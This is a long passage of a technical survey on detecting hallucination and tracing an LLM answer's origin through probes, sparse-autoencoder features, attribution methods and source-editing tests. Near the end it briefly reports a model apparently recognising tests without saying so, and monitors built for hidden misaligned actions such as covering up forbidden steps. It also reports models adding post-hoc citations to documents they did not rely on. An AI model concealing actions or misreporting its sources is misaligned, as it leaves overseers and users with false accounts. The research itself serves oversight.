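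For every token, a transformer stores vectors called keys and values, which later tokens can attend to. Afendulev and colleagues copied the stored vectors for the question and answer from one run into another, leaving the words and the document unchanged. In every eligible case, the model's report switched to match the run the vectors came from. Deleting or replacing the document after the answer never changed the report. The report therefore depended on what the model had computed while answering, not on rereading the document.

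They also fitted a direction to the difference between runs with a supporting document and runs with an irrelevant one. They then shifted the stored values along this direction while the model answered questions about false documents, such as one that named Tokyo as France's capital. The instructions always favored the source opposite to the shift. Shifting toward memory switched 71% of OLMo-3-7B's answers and 51% of Qwen3-8B's from the document's claim to the remembered answer. Shifting toward the document switched 85% and 73% the other way. Random directions of the same size switched at most 4%, except in one condition where they switched 24%.

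This is better evidence than a probe score, because the same direction changed both the report and the source of the answer. But it doesn't show what the direction represents. When the document gives Paris as the capital, the model may still have answered from memory, as it may have with Berlin. The state could record that the document contained an answer, that the model used it, or some of both, and Afendulev and colleagues say their experiments don't distinguish between these possibilities. AttriWiki can't be used to distinguish them either, because each of its examples has only one available source, which the model has to use.

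### From a single name to a whole answer

None of this yet shows that a probe could find the point where the parcel answer stops following its record. Brink and colleagues read their probe at a name, in a completion that contains little else. In the parcel answer, the obvious place to read it would be "Memphis", four words after the onset. Brink and colleagues report that the method struggles in more natural text with no clear entity, and they suggest scoring whole spans instead. AttriWiki also leaves out most numbers and dates, so the probe's training data included little like "A-4471" or "14 December".

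A probe trained on the first generated token may not work on the fiftieth, because by then the model is computing its hidden states partly from the tokens it has already generated. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) finds that the hidden states of generated tokens behave differently from those of prompt tokens.

Invented details raise a more basic problem, because a probe with two labels has to choose one even when neither fits. Neither memory nor the record could supply "storms", so it belongs in the bottom right cell of the table above, for which AttriWiki has no training examples. Tighidet and colleagues also discarded answers that matched neither source. The probe might well label invented details "memory", since it gave that label to nearly all the WebQuestions answers, some of which were presumably wrong guesses. If that held in longer answers,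 the probe could still be useful for finding onsets, but its "memory" label would mean "not from the source".

Each model also needs its own probe, and updating a model can require new data because the update changes what the model knows. Adding Qwen to AttriWiki took only $2.33 of GPT-4o-mini usage and at most about ten hours on one GPU, and the probe trains in under a minute. But the method requires access to the model's hidden states.

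The closest thing to a token-by-token test comes from Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025), in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*. They used prompts that told a model to rely on the context, on its memory, or on both, and learned one direction in the hidden state for each source. At every token of a longer text, they measured how far the state extended along each direction:

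memory share = |m · h| / (|m · h| + |c · h|)

Here m is the memory direction and c is the context direction. In RAGTruth, the memory share averaged 0.54 in answers with hallucinations and 0.51 in the others. Adjusting the hidden states along these directions reduced the number of hallucinated answers from 243 to 193 out of 450, so the directions have some influence on errors. But the difference in memory share is small, and the averages cover whole answers. Islam and colleagues did not test whether the share rises at the words that annotators marked as hallucinated, so it could be slightly higher throughout a hallucinated answer.

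As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published the direct experiment of reading an origin probe at every token of a long answer and scoring it against known switch points. The answers would need to mix three kinds of content. Facts about fictitious people and places, like those in the documents of *MemoReason* (2026), could only come from the source. Well-known facts that the source omits would have to come from memory. Questions that neither the source nor memory can answer would tend to produce invented content. The main results would be how well the probe ranks tokens and how far its first alarm is from the switch point.

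Such an experiment would also have to separate the model's internal trace from the text itself. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) offers a useful control, running the same continuation after two different prompts, so any difference in the hidden states must come from the prompt. Researchers could run the parcel sentence once after the original record and once after a record that gives storms in Memphis as the cause. They should also give the same pairs to a text-only detector and a probe on an observer model, since either could detect the added cause.

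The real test of origin is the top left cell of the table, where the model knows a fact and the source also contains it. Comparing texts doesn't help there, and *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) finds that existing methods for tracing answers to their context are near chance at telling source from memory. The value-replacement test that Abbas and colleagues use can label such cases in natural answers. Of 220 claims that Qwen2.5-7B could have made without any passage, 191 followed the altered passage. A probe that only detected what the model knows would get most of the 220 wrong, but Abbas and colleagues did not test any method that reads hidden states.

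## Does the model register that it lacks a fact?

An origin probe has no label for the invented storms, which came from neither the record nor the model's memory. A signal that the model lacks a fact would be more useful. If hidden states differ when a model lacks the fact it needs, a probe might detect that difference as the invention begins.

Researchers have found signals that models register when they lack a fact, but mostly by asking questions without giving the models a source. They measured whether a model could recall something or whether its answer was true. A detector built on either signal could miss a true detail that the source doesn't contain.

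### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for these signals with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each direction d is a *feature*, and the number a in front of it measures how active that feature is. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalizes every a that isn't zero, so only a few features are active on any one token. Ideally, each feature then corresponds to something a person can name.

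The researchers asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they dropped the rest. They then read the features at the last token of each name and scored them:

score = share of unknown names on which the feature is active − share of known names on which it is active

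A feature active on 90% of unknown players and 5% of known ones would score 0.85, the difference between the two rates. For features that respond to known names, the subtraction is reversed. To find features that weren't specific to athletes or films, Ferrando and colleagues picked the ones whose lowest score across the four types was highest.

The best features were in the middle layers. The "unknown" feature was active on an invented player called Wilson Brown, a film called "20 Angry Men" and the misspelled name "Michael Joordan". It was also active more often on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

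To test whether the features affect behavior, the researchers used *steering*, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the hidden state while the model runs:

new h = h + αd

On 100 questions about unknown names, strengthening the "unknown" feature made Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every time. Strengthening the "known" feature lowered the refusal rate only slightly, though in one case it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it had declined to discuss without the steering. Editing the weights so that no component could write along the "unknown" direction sharply reduced refusals. The steering was strong, adding a vector about twice as long as the hidden state. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

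The features also affect recall. Some attention heads in later layers move facts from the position of a name to the end of the prompt. These heads attend less to unknown names, and strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced their attention even to known ones. The model's own statements were less reliable than the features. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned toward "yes" even for unknown names.

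A model can recognize a name without knowing a particular fact about it. For example, it can have plenty of information about Memphis but none about a storm that delayed one parcel. Conversely, it has never seen the order number A-4471, but the record supplies the facts about that order. A detector that flagged unfamiliar names would therefore tend to flag the order number, even though it was copied from the record, and miss the invented reference to Memphis.

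Another feature may be more relevant to missing details. The researchers compared the hidden states of a Gemma 2B chat model just before correct and incorrect answers, excluding refusals, and found one feature that separated the two with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, this feature was most active on statements that something is unknown or undisclosed, such as a report that investigators are still looking for the cause of a fire. The parcel record has a similar gap. But the researchers read the feature before the answer began, so it gives only one warning for the whole answer. They also tested it on questions that didn't come with a source.

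### A refusal that recognition suppresses

According to Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), the model refuses to answer by default, and a "known entity" signal suppresses the refusal when the model recognizes a name. In this account, the model can make something up when it recognizes the name but lacks the fact in question, because the signal suppresses the refusal anyway.

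This fits Ferrando and colleagues' main finding that recognition affects whether a model answers, but the details match less well. If refusal were only a default, strengthening the "known" signal should have removed most refusals in Gemma 2 2B. It had little effect, while removing the "unknown" direction had a large one. Gemma may rely more on an active signal that a name is unfamiliar. The two groups studied different models, so both accounts could be right.

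A misfiring signal helps explain why a model attempts a question it should decline, but it doesn't obviously explain why an answer starts inventing partway through. In the order example, the model had the status and the date, so it was right to start answering. It went wrong by continuing after "December". A refusal mechanism could prevent this only if it also operated between claims. Ferrando and colleagues' experiments used questions that call for a single fact, so they don't show whether it does.

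### Scoring names in long answers

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, did train probes on long answers. They focused on *entities*, such as people, places, dates and citations, because these have clearer boundaries than claims. Their method has four steps:

1. A model writes a long answer to a prompt that asks for as many specific details as possible. The topics include science, famous people and court cases.
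2. Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, finds the entities and labels each one "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". The last two both count as hallucinated.
3. Each token in an entity gets that entity's label.
4. A linear probe reads the hidden state of each token, from a layer about 95% of the way through the model, and learns to predict the label.

A stronger version adds LoRA adapters, small trainable matrices inserted into the model's layers, so that training can adjust the hidden states as well as the probe. This can also change what the model writes, so Obeso and colleagues recommend a penalty that keeps its output close to the original model's.

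The probe gives every token a score, and the score for an entity is the highest one inside it:

entity score = max of p over the tokens in the entity

Using the maximum makes sense because a single token may carry the error. If the model writes "born in 2002" and only the year is wrong, the probe might give the last two digits 0.9 and everything else 0.1, for an entity score of 0.9. Training uses the same rule. It begins with a loss on every token and gradually shifts to a loss on the highest score in each entity:

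loss = (1 − ω) × token loss + ω × entity loss

where ω rises from 0 to 1. By the end, the probe needs only one high score per hallucinated entity, and nothing in the loss requires that score to fall on the first token. The method is therefore better at finding which entity is wrong than at finding the onset. Like an origin probe, it might respond only at "Memphis" in the order example.

The table compares AUROC on Llama-3.3-70B for the probes, semantic entropy and token entropy. SEReDeEP also uses semantic entropy. Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

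| Test data | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench, long medical answers | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA, short answers | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH, worked solutions | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes' advantage is largest on long answers. A probe trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than a probe trained on long ones, so the cheaper short-answer data can't replace long-answer data.

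Even with these scores, the probe makes many errors. At a threshold that flags 10% of the sound entities, the LoRA probe caught 72% of the hallucinated ones on LongFact. In an answer with 80 sound entities and 20 hallucinated ones, it would catch about 14 hallucinations and raise 8 false alarms. The test counts only entities that the annotation marked, so it excludes false alarms on ordinary words such as "should".

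Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping the model as soon as any token's score crossed a threshold and replacing the answer with "I don't know". On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Llama-3.3-70B normally attempts about 80% and gets fewer than 30% of those right. Stopping it raised its accuracy on the questions it attempted, but reducing errors meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers.

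Errors in the labels probably lower the scores. A human annotator agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 entities. In a separate test with planted mistakes, Claude found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

### True in the world, absent from the record

The labels come from a web search, so they record whether a detail is true, or at least whether someone can confirm it online. They don't record whether a source supplied with the question supports it. The two kinds of label can point in opposite directions:

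| Detail in the answer | Does the source support it? | Probable web-search label |
|---|---|---|
| Memphis is in Tennessee | no | supported |
| the order number A-4471, copied from a private record | yes | insufficient information, so hallucinated |
| a false date copied from an outdated passage | yes | not supported |
| the parcel is late because of storms in Memphis | no | insufficient information, so hallucinated |

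A probe that learned these labels perfectly should pass a true detail that the tool never returned, even when the reply must contain only what is in the record. It should also flag the private order number, which the tool did return, though a trained probe might still give the number a low score because it appears in the context. Obeso and colleagues note that their method doesn't target text that contradicts a supplied source.

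Another result raises doubts about whether the probes detect a model's awareness that it lacks a fact. The researchers trained a LoRA probe for each of five models and tested it on answers from the other four. AUROC usually fell by only 0.02 to 0.04, and probes on larger models did better regardless of which model had written the answer. Much of the signal is therefore available to a model that didn't write the answer, as it was when SmolLM2 read Mistral's answers. The probe may measure how well a name or date fits what the reading model has learned. But the models may also lack many of the same facts because they learned from similar text, so this result doesn't rule out a signal of ignorance.

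### Do the signals track truth or recall?

A model can give a false answer by drawing on a real association. For example, Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago", so a model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, so errors like this look much like correct answers.

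The researchers gave LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 unfinished sentences based on facts from Wikidata, a public database. For each wrong answer, they stopped the model from attending to the subject of the sentence and measured how much its next-token probabilities changed, using the same divergence as ReDeEP. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error an *associated hallucination*, because it depended on what the model had stored about the subject. Otherwise they called it *unassociated*. LLaMA produced 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

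The researchers then tested how well five signals separate each kind of error from correct answers. The scores are AUROCs:

| Signal | LLaMA, associated | LLaMA, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
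| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Every signal does well on unassociated errors and poorly on associated ones. Answer probability and popularity are no better than guessing on associated errors. Hidden states do somewhat better, but not well enough for practical use.

This result follows partly from the definitions. Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors by how much they depended on attention to the subject, so it's no surprise that attention can't separate associated errors from correct answers. They acknowledge this, but they found the same pattern when they corrupted the hidden states at the subject or the last token instead.

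They also tried to train LLaMA to refuse. After training on unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind. It refused only 28% of questions that had led to associated errors, which is no more than the 29.5% it refused among questions it had previously answered correctly. Training on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate on them to only 33%.

Associated errors, the harder kind, make up a larger share of errors when the subject is well known. For roughly the most popular third of subjects, measured by Wikipedia page views, 14% of LLaMA's answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated, so nearly three in ten errors were associated. For the least popular subjects, almost every error was unassociated.

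The same data offer some defense of probes, because hidden states may carry a weaker signal of correctness alongside the strong signal of recall. If they reflected only recall, probes should do no better on associated errors than answer probability does, but on LLaMA the last-token probe scored 0.69 and answer probability scored 0.49. Cheang and colleagues also tested only short completions, with 2,000 training examples per probe, and Obeso and colleagues' results suggest that probes for long answers need long training examples.

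The MATH results are a better argument that the probes detect more than familiarity with a name. Obeso and colleagues trained their probes to find wrong names and dates, but the probes also separated correct from incorrect mathematical solutions, where the error usually isn't a missing fact about a person or place. Semantic entropy also worked fairly well there, and on Llama-3.1-8B it matched the linear probe at 0.85, so the probes may be detecting general uncertainty.

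A high overall score doesn't settle the matter, however. AUROC on a mixture of errors is the average of the AUROCs for each kind, weighted by its share. In Cheang and colleagues' LLaMA data, 16% of errors were associated. A probe that scored 0.93 on the others and guessed on these would get

0.84 × 0.93 + 0.16 × 0.50 = 0.86

which is almost the linear probe's score on LongFact. Obeso and colleagues didn't divide their errors in this way, so their probes could be detecting mostly the easier kind.

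The objection applies differently to answers written from a tool result. No model has learned associations with order A-4471, so an invented cause should resemble an unassociated error, which is the easy kind to detect. But the correct date, "14 December", isn't recalled from training either, so a probe that detects the absence of recall might flag both. The prompts in these experiments contained no source, so the results don't show whether a probe can distinguish details copied from the record from those the model invented.

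### How much of the score comes from the benchmark?

A probe can also score high because of the test's design. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) ran 22 detection methods on Llama-3.3-70B with six datasets. They report that the prompts in four of the datasets contain both a correct answer and a hallucinated one, which could let a detector pick out the hallucination from its wording.

A control experiment used no hidden states and measured only the similarity between the words of the hallucinated and reference answers, giving rarer words more weight. It reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on legal questions, 0.71 on medical questions and 0.69 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Because the control uses the reference answer, it shows how much the wording could reveal, but it doesn't show that a given probe used the wording.

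A more direct test supports their argument. DRIFT, their probe for reading differences between layers, scored 0.96 on the usual form of HaluEval but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own responses. Other probes didn't benefit from the usual format. SAPLMA, an older probe that reads one layer at the last token, scored only 0.54 on HaluEval.

The two remaining datasets have no reference answer in the prompt. On one of them, HaluBench, SAPLMA and DRIFT both reached 0.91, and both averaged 0.88 across twelve models. Most methods that don't need labeled examples stayed below 0.7. This is the study's best evidence for supervised probes, but the text control has two conflicting published scores on HaluBench, 0.77 in the main results and about 0.50 in a summary diagram. If 0.77 is right, wording alone accounts for a good part of the probes' success.

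The other dataset is RAGTruth, where models answer from a source. Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on it, although their results list one method at 0.78 and another at 0.39. ReDeEP and other methods reached 0.7 to 0.8 on RAGTruth with smaller models, so the difference needs an explanation.

One likely reason is the small amount of data. The study used 500 RAGTruth examples and kept a fifth for testing, which left about 400 to train a probe whose input has 49,164 numbers. RAGTruth also labels answers from older models, so Llama-3.3-70B was presumably processing text it hadn't generated. These scores are therefore weak evidence that hidden states contain no signal of unsupported text, but they show that a good result on general questions may not carry over to answers based on a source. A DRIFT probe trained on HaluBench scored 0.52 on RAGTruth,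 though one trained on RAGTruth did no better.

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, studied what the signal looks like inside the model. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters read factual and hallucinated answers from three existing datasets. For each combination of model and dataset, the researchers computed the difference between the two average hidden states:

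δ = average state after hallucinated answers − average state after factual answers

They then tested how much of the detection depends on this one direction, the *mean shift*:

| What the classifier reads | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The whole hidden state, with a penalty on large weights | 0.952 |
| The whole hidden state, without the penalty | 0.928 |
| The mean shift and four other directions | 0.891 |
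| The mean shift alone | 0.834 |
| Everything except the mean shift | 0.499 |

None of the twelve more elaborate designs beat the simple probe in the first row. This result is useful in practice because much recent work has gone into more complicated probes.

Removing δ makes the two groups' averages equal in the training data, and logistic regression then does best by giving every example the same score. The drop to 0.499 would therefore occur even if the probe were detecting the answer's length or style. The 0.834 for a single direction is better evidence that the signal is simple.

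Lee and colleagues give several reasons to think the signal isn't an artifact. Answer length predicts the label with an AUROC of at most 0.61, and correcting for length barely changes the probe's score. Probes trained on random labels perform at chance. The pattern appears in all three model families. Strengthening the direction in Qwen2.5-7B made the model choose true answers on TruthfulQA less often, and removing it made the model choose them more often.

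The Qwen experiment is the best of these arguments because it shows that the direction affects the model's choices. The others mostly rule out length and chance as explanations. A probe could still respond to other differences in how people or models wrote the two sets of answers, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that ruling this out would require tests on freely generated text.

In their own small test of that kind, a Qwen2.5-7B chat model answered 817 TruthfulQA questions itself. The direction learned from the existing answers scored 0.477 on the model's answers, slightly worse than guessing. The direction learned from the model's own answers was almost at right angles to the original one (cosine −0.095). Directions from different datasets also had little in common (cosine about 0.12).

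Some probes avoid this problem. Obeso and colleagues trained theirs on answers models wrote freely, with no reference answer in the prompt, and the probes still worked on medical questions that weren't in their training data. But a score from ready-made pairs of true and false answers is weak evidence of whether a probe would detect a model starting to invent something in its own reply.

### Turning hidden states into text

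A probe can find only what its labels describe. Several newer tools are instead designed to express a hidden state in words, which could reveal something nobody thought to label.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one that Anthropic developed. It starts with two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, turns a hidden state into a short description, and the other, the reconstructor, tries to recover the hidden state from the description alone. Reinforcement learning trains both to reduce

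error = distance between h and reconstructor(verbalizer(h))

A description that leaves out something important makes the hidden state harder to recover. In the order example, an engineer could check whether the description at "December" mentions that the cause of the delay is missing.

However, the description itself might be wrong. Training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than accurate or readable text, and the verbalizer is a language model that can add details of its own. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, but individual phrases still need checking. When they examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool pointed to cases where the model seemed to recognize a test without mentioning it, and they confirmed the findings with other methods.

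A simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, applies one linear map at each layer to list the concepts a hidden state represents. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present an improved version that more reliably shows the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, though they describe the results in that series as preliminary.

These tools are part of a wider shift toward practical work in interpretability, the study of what happens inside models. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it was moving from ambitious reverse-engineering toward solving practical problems directly. Anthropic's team has since made a similar change, and now gives more weight to work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, December 3, 2026). Anthropic already runs production monitors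 based on tools that turn internal activity into text, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

The team mainly wants to monitor misaligned behavior that a model doesn't put into words, such as an attempt to cover up a forbidden action. An invented reason for a late parcel is a different problem, because the error is already visible in the text and the model may have no hidden aim. Researchers would have to test these tools token by token to show that they can find where invention starts, and origin probes still need the same kind of test.

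## Does removing or altering the source reveal what a span depended on?

Probes and attention detectors observe a model as it answers. A more direct test is to change the source and check whether the answer changes. If "14 December" came from the order record, deleting the date from the record should make the model less likely to write it. If the model invented "Memphis", deleting any part of the record should leave that word about as likely as before.

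*ContextCite* calls this task *context attribution*, which means giving each part of the source a score for how much it contributed to a chosen span of the answer. The scores indicate where the span came from, not whether the source supports it. They work well when the model could have gotten the content only from the source, and poorly when the model also learned the fact in training.

### Deleting one part at a time

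The simplest method is *leave-one-out*. Software removes one part of the source, keeps the answer fixed, and measures how far the probability of a span falls:

score = log p(span | full source, answer so far) − log p(span | source without that part, answer so far)

Suppose a model gives these probabilities to three spans in the order example:

| Deleted from the record | "delayed" | "14 December" | "Memphis" |
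|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| the status field | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| the new_date field | 0.78 | 0.01 | 0.30 |

Deleting the date lowers the probability of "14 December" from 0.90 to 0.01, for a score of log(0.90/0.01), or 4.5. Deleting the status field gives "delayed" a score of only 1.4, because a field called new_date still suggests a delay. Deleting either field gives "Memphis" a score of zero, which is consistent with an invented detail.

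If the model had miscopied the date as "15 December", deleting the field would probably have made that date less likely too, so the method can also distinguish a copying error from an invention.

However, a score of zero doesn't prove that a span is invented. Words such as "is" and "and" score close to zero because grammar makes them likely with or without the record. A grounded detail also scores close to zero when the answer repeats it, because the model can copy it from its own earlier words.

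### Deleting many parts at random

Leave-one-out needs a separate run of the model for every part of the source, which is slow for long documents. *ContextCite* needs fewer runs because it deletes many parts at once:

1. Software splits the source into parts, usually sentences.
2. It creates 32 to 256 versions of the source, keeping or deleting each part at random.
3. For each version, it computes the probability p of the original span and converts it to log(p / (1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit.
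4. It fits a linear formula that predicts this value from the parts present:

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

The value v is 1 if a part is present and 0 if it isn't, and each weight w becomes that part's score. The fitting procedure, LASSO, penalizes large weights and sets many to exactly zero, which suits the task because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for a source of 98 sentences.

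In the order example, the date field would get a weight of about 6.8 for "14 December" before any penalty, and every field would get zero for "Memphis". When no part of the source gets a high weight, the model may have drawn on its memory or invented the content.

The formula predicts the effects of deletion well. A common test measures the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of new random deletions. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, ContextCite scored 0.87 to 0.97 on this test with Llama-3-8B across three datasets.

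Llama-3-8B also judged more accurately whether its own answers were correct when it was given only the highest-scoring sentences instead of the whole source. In this check, the scores identify the sentences an answer depended on, and the model then judges whether those sentences support it.

### Learning the effects of deletion from attention

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, avoid repeating the deletions for every new answer. Their method, AT2, learns one weight θ for each attention head and scores a part of the source by the attention it receives:

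score = sum over heads of (θ × average attention from the span to that part)

Learning the weights for AT2 required about 64,000 runs of the model, using 2,000 examples with 32 random deletions each. After that, scoring a new answer takes less than half the time of a single run. AT2 matched methods that need many deletions per answer, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where a plain average over all attention heads did badly. Weights learned on general instructions worked nearly as well as those learned on the task itself.

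Lookback Lens also learns a weight for each attention head, but it learns from labels that mark errors, while AT2 learns from the measured effects of deletion. AT2's scores therefore have a clearer causal meaning, but they also miss any dependence that deletion misses.

*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) also aims to reduce the computation required. It studies how many runs are provably enough to estimate every leave-one-out score at once, under a stability assumption.

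### Comparing predictions with and without the source

A simpler experiment is to run the model over the same answer twice, once with the source and once with the whole source removed, and compare its predictions at each token. Possible measures are the change in the token's probability, the change in entropy, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ReDeEP uses to compare layers.

Removing the whole source can't show which passage mattered, but it is better suited to finding where invention starts. Two runs, one with the source and one without, give a score for every token, however long the answer is. In the order example, the difference between the runs should be large at "delayed" and "14 December" and small from "because" onward. It would also be small at "should", so a detector would have to look for names, dates and other specific content that barely depends on the source.

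### When something else can supply the same fact

Deleting a passage may not reveal that an answer depended on it if the model can get the same information elsewhere. Suppose the record gives the delivery date twice. Deleting either copy leaves the probability of "14 December" at 0.90, so leave-one-out gives both copies a score of zero, although the model could not have found the date anywhere else. ContextCite does better because its random deletions sometimes remove both copies, but it splits the weight of 6.8 between them, giving each 3.4.

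Retrieved passages often overlap in this way. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) adds near-duplicate passages to prompts and finds that such methods fail when the context is redundant.

Tools can also return redundant information. *CodeV* (2025) describes a model that uses tools to work on images, for example by cropping them. Altering the images that the tools returned changed about 8% to 10% of the model's final answers, compared with 1% to 5% for two earlier models. The earlier models may have ignored the tools, but a crop also repeats part of an image the model already has, so they may have relied on the original instead.

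Deleting a passage from the prompt doesn't remove any memory the model has of the same fact. If a model gives "Berlin" a probability of 0.99 with the passage and 0.97 without it, the score is close to zero whether or not the model used the passage. A low score can therefore mean that the passage was irrelevant, that the model ignored it, or that the model used it but could have answered without it.

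*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* tests this by controlling which texts a model is fine-tuned on. Its dataset, WMDP-Cyber++, contains 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity. Each question comes with six pieces of text, three from a collection used to fine-tune the model and three from a collection left out of fine-tuning. The researchers compared four attribution methods, including ContextCite, before and after fine-tuning Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B.

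After fine-tuning, the methods ranked the same pieces of text differently than before. Agreement between the old and new rankings was only 0.34 to 0.56, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top places. The three methods that use the probability of the answer also tended to give lower scores, as expected if the model now had a second copy of the information.

The researchers then used the scores to label each piece of text as something the model had learned or something new. They kept only questions that the model could answer without any text after fine-tuning but not before. The best method got 52% of the labels right, compared with 50% for guessing. So although ContextCite can predict the effects of deletion almost perfectly, its scores barely help determine whether the model already had the information in memory.

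The paper treats a change in ranking as a fault, because a passage that contains the answer still contains it after training. That is reasonable when the goal is to find useful evidence, but when the goal is to find where an answer came from, a lower score could be correct if the fine-tuned model had stopped using the passage. The test can't show whether a lower score is a fault, because its labels record which texts the model saw in training, not which ones it used for a given answer.

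### Citations added after the fact

A model can add a citation to an answer that it recalled from training, as in the Berlin example. Wallat and colleagues call this *post-rationalization*. Many products ask the model to cite its sources, but these experiments are still needed to check whether the answer depended on them.

They looked for it in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. They took short cited phrases from its answers, such as "Emperor penguin", added each phrase to the end of another document, and asked the question again. The phrase alone gives no evidence for the answer, so the model shouldn't cite that document to support it.

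The model cited 12% of the altered documents when they were chosen at random. It cited 57% of those it had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% of those it had cited for something else. Matching words can evidently lead the model to cite a document.

These figures don't measure how often the model answers from memory. The planted phrases were meant to provoke bad citations, and the passage that originally supported the answer could still be in the prompt. The model may have read the answer there and then added a second, spurious citation.

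van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined how Llama-3.1-8B decides whether to cite. They ran each question with a relevant document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and with an unrelated one. Then they copied internal activations from one run into the other and measured how this changed the model's preference for an opening citation bracket over a full stop:

effect = (patched preference − unrelated preference) / (relevant preference − unrelated preference)

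An effect of 1 means the copied activation fully restored the preference for citing. No single component came close to 1, but many contributed. One of the most important signals was at the word "Uganda" in the question. The question was the same in both runs, so this signal must have come from the document, and it probably marked that the name had already appeared. The signal at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the most important.

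Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model may choose a citation through a shortcut that runs alongside the process that produces the answer. Their evidence fits this conclusion, but they didn't map how the model produces the answer, so the two processes might share components. The unrelated documents also lacked the name in the question. A document that mentions Uganda without giving its capital would better test whether the model responds to the name or to the evidence.

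### Replacing a value instead of deleting it

If a fact is deleted from the source, the model can still supply it from what it learned in training. Replacing the fact with a false one makes the source conflict with that training. If a passage now gives the wrong year, a model that follows the passage should repeat the wrong year, while one that relies on its training should give the right one.

Abbas and colleagues used this method to measure how often cited answers come from memory. It has four steps:

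1. The model answers a question using five retrieved passages.
2. Software finds a number, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages but not in the question.
3. It replaces that number throughout the passages, including their titles, with a false one. Years move by 18 to 40 years by default.
4. The model answers again. If it gives the false number, the claim counts as coming from the context. If it gives the original number, the claim counts as coming from memory.

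Qwen2.5-7B still answered that the Seljuk Empire began in 1037 when the edited passages dated it to 1866. But when they dated the first iPhone to 1967, the model answered 1967, which is absurd but did come from the source.

They tested six models on 800 questions from ASQA, a dataset of factual questions that call for longer answers:

| Model | Claims with a clear result | From memory | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
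| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 498 | 6 | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 417 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 456 | 38 | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 426 | 35 | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 420 | 56 | 13.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 446 | 70 | 15.7% |

Larger Qwen models relied on memory more often, presumably because they store more knowledge. The rate also varied by model family, with Llama-3.1-8B relying on memory almost twice as often as the similarly sized Qwen2.5-7B. The four largest models attached citations to 89% to 100% of their claims from memory, about the same share as for claims from the passages.

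The first version of the experiment gave much higher rates because the software changed the text of the passages but not their titles. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could contain the false year 2029 while the title still gave the correct one. A model that took the year from the title would be counted as using its memory. Human annotators exposed the problem when they disagreed with the automatic labels. Correcting it lowered the rate from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. Anyone repeating the experiment has to change the value everywhere it appears.

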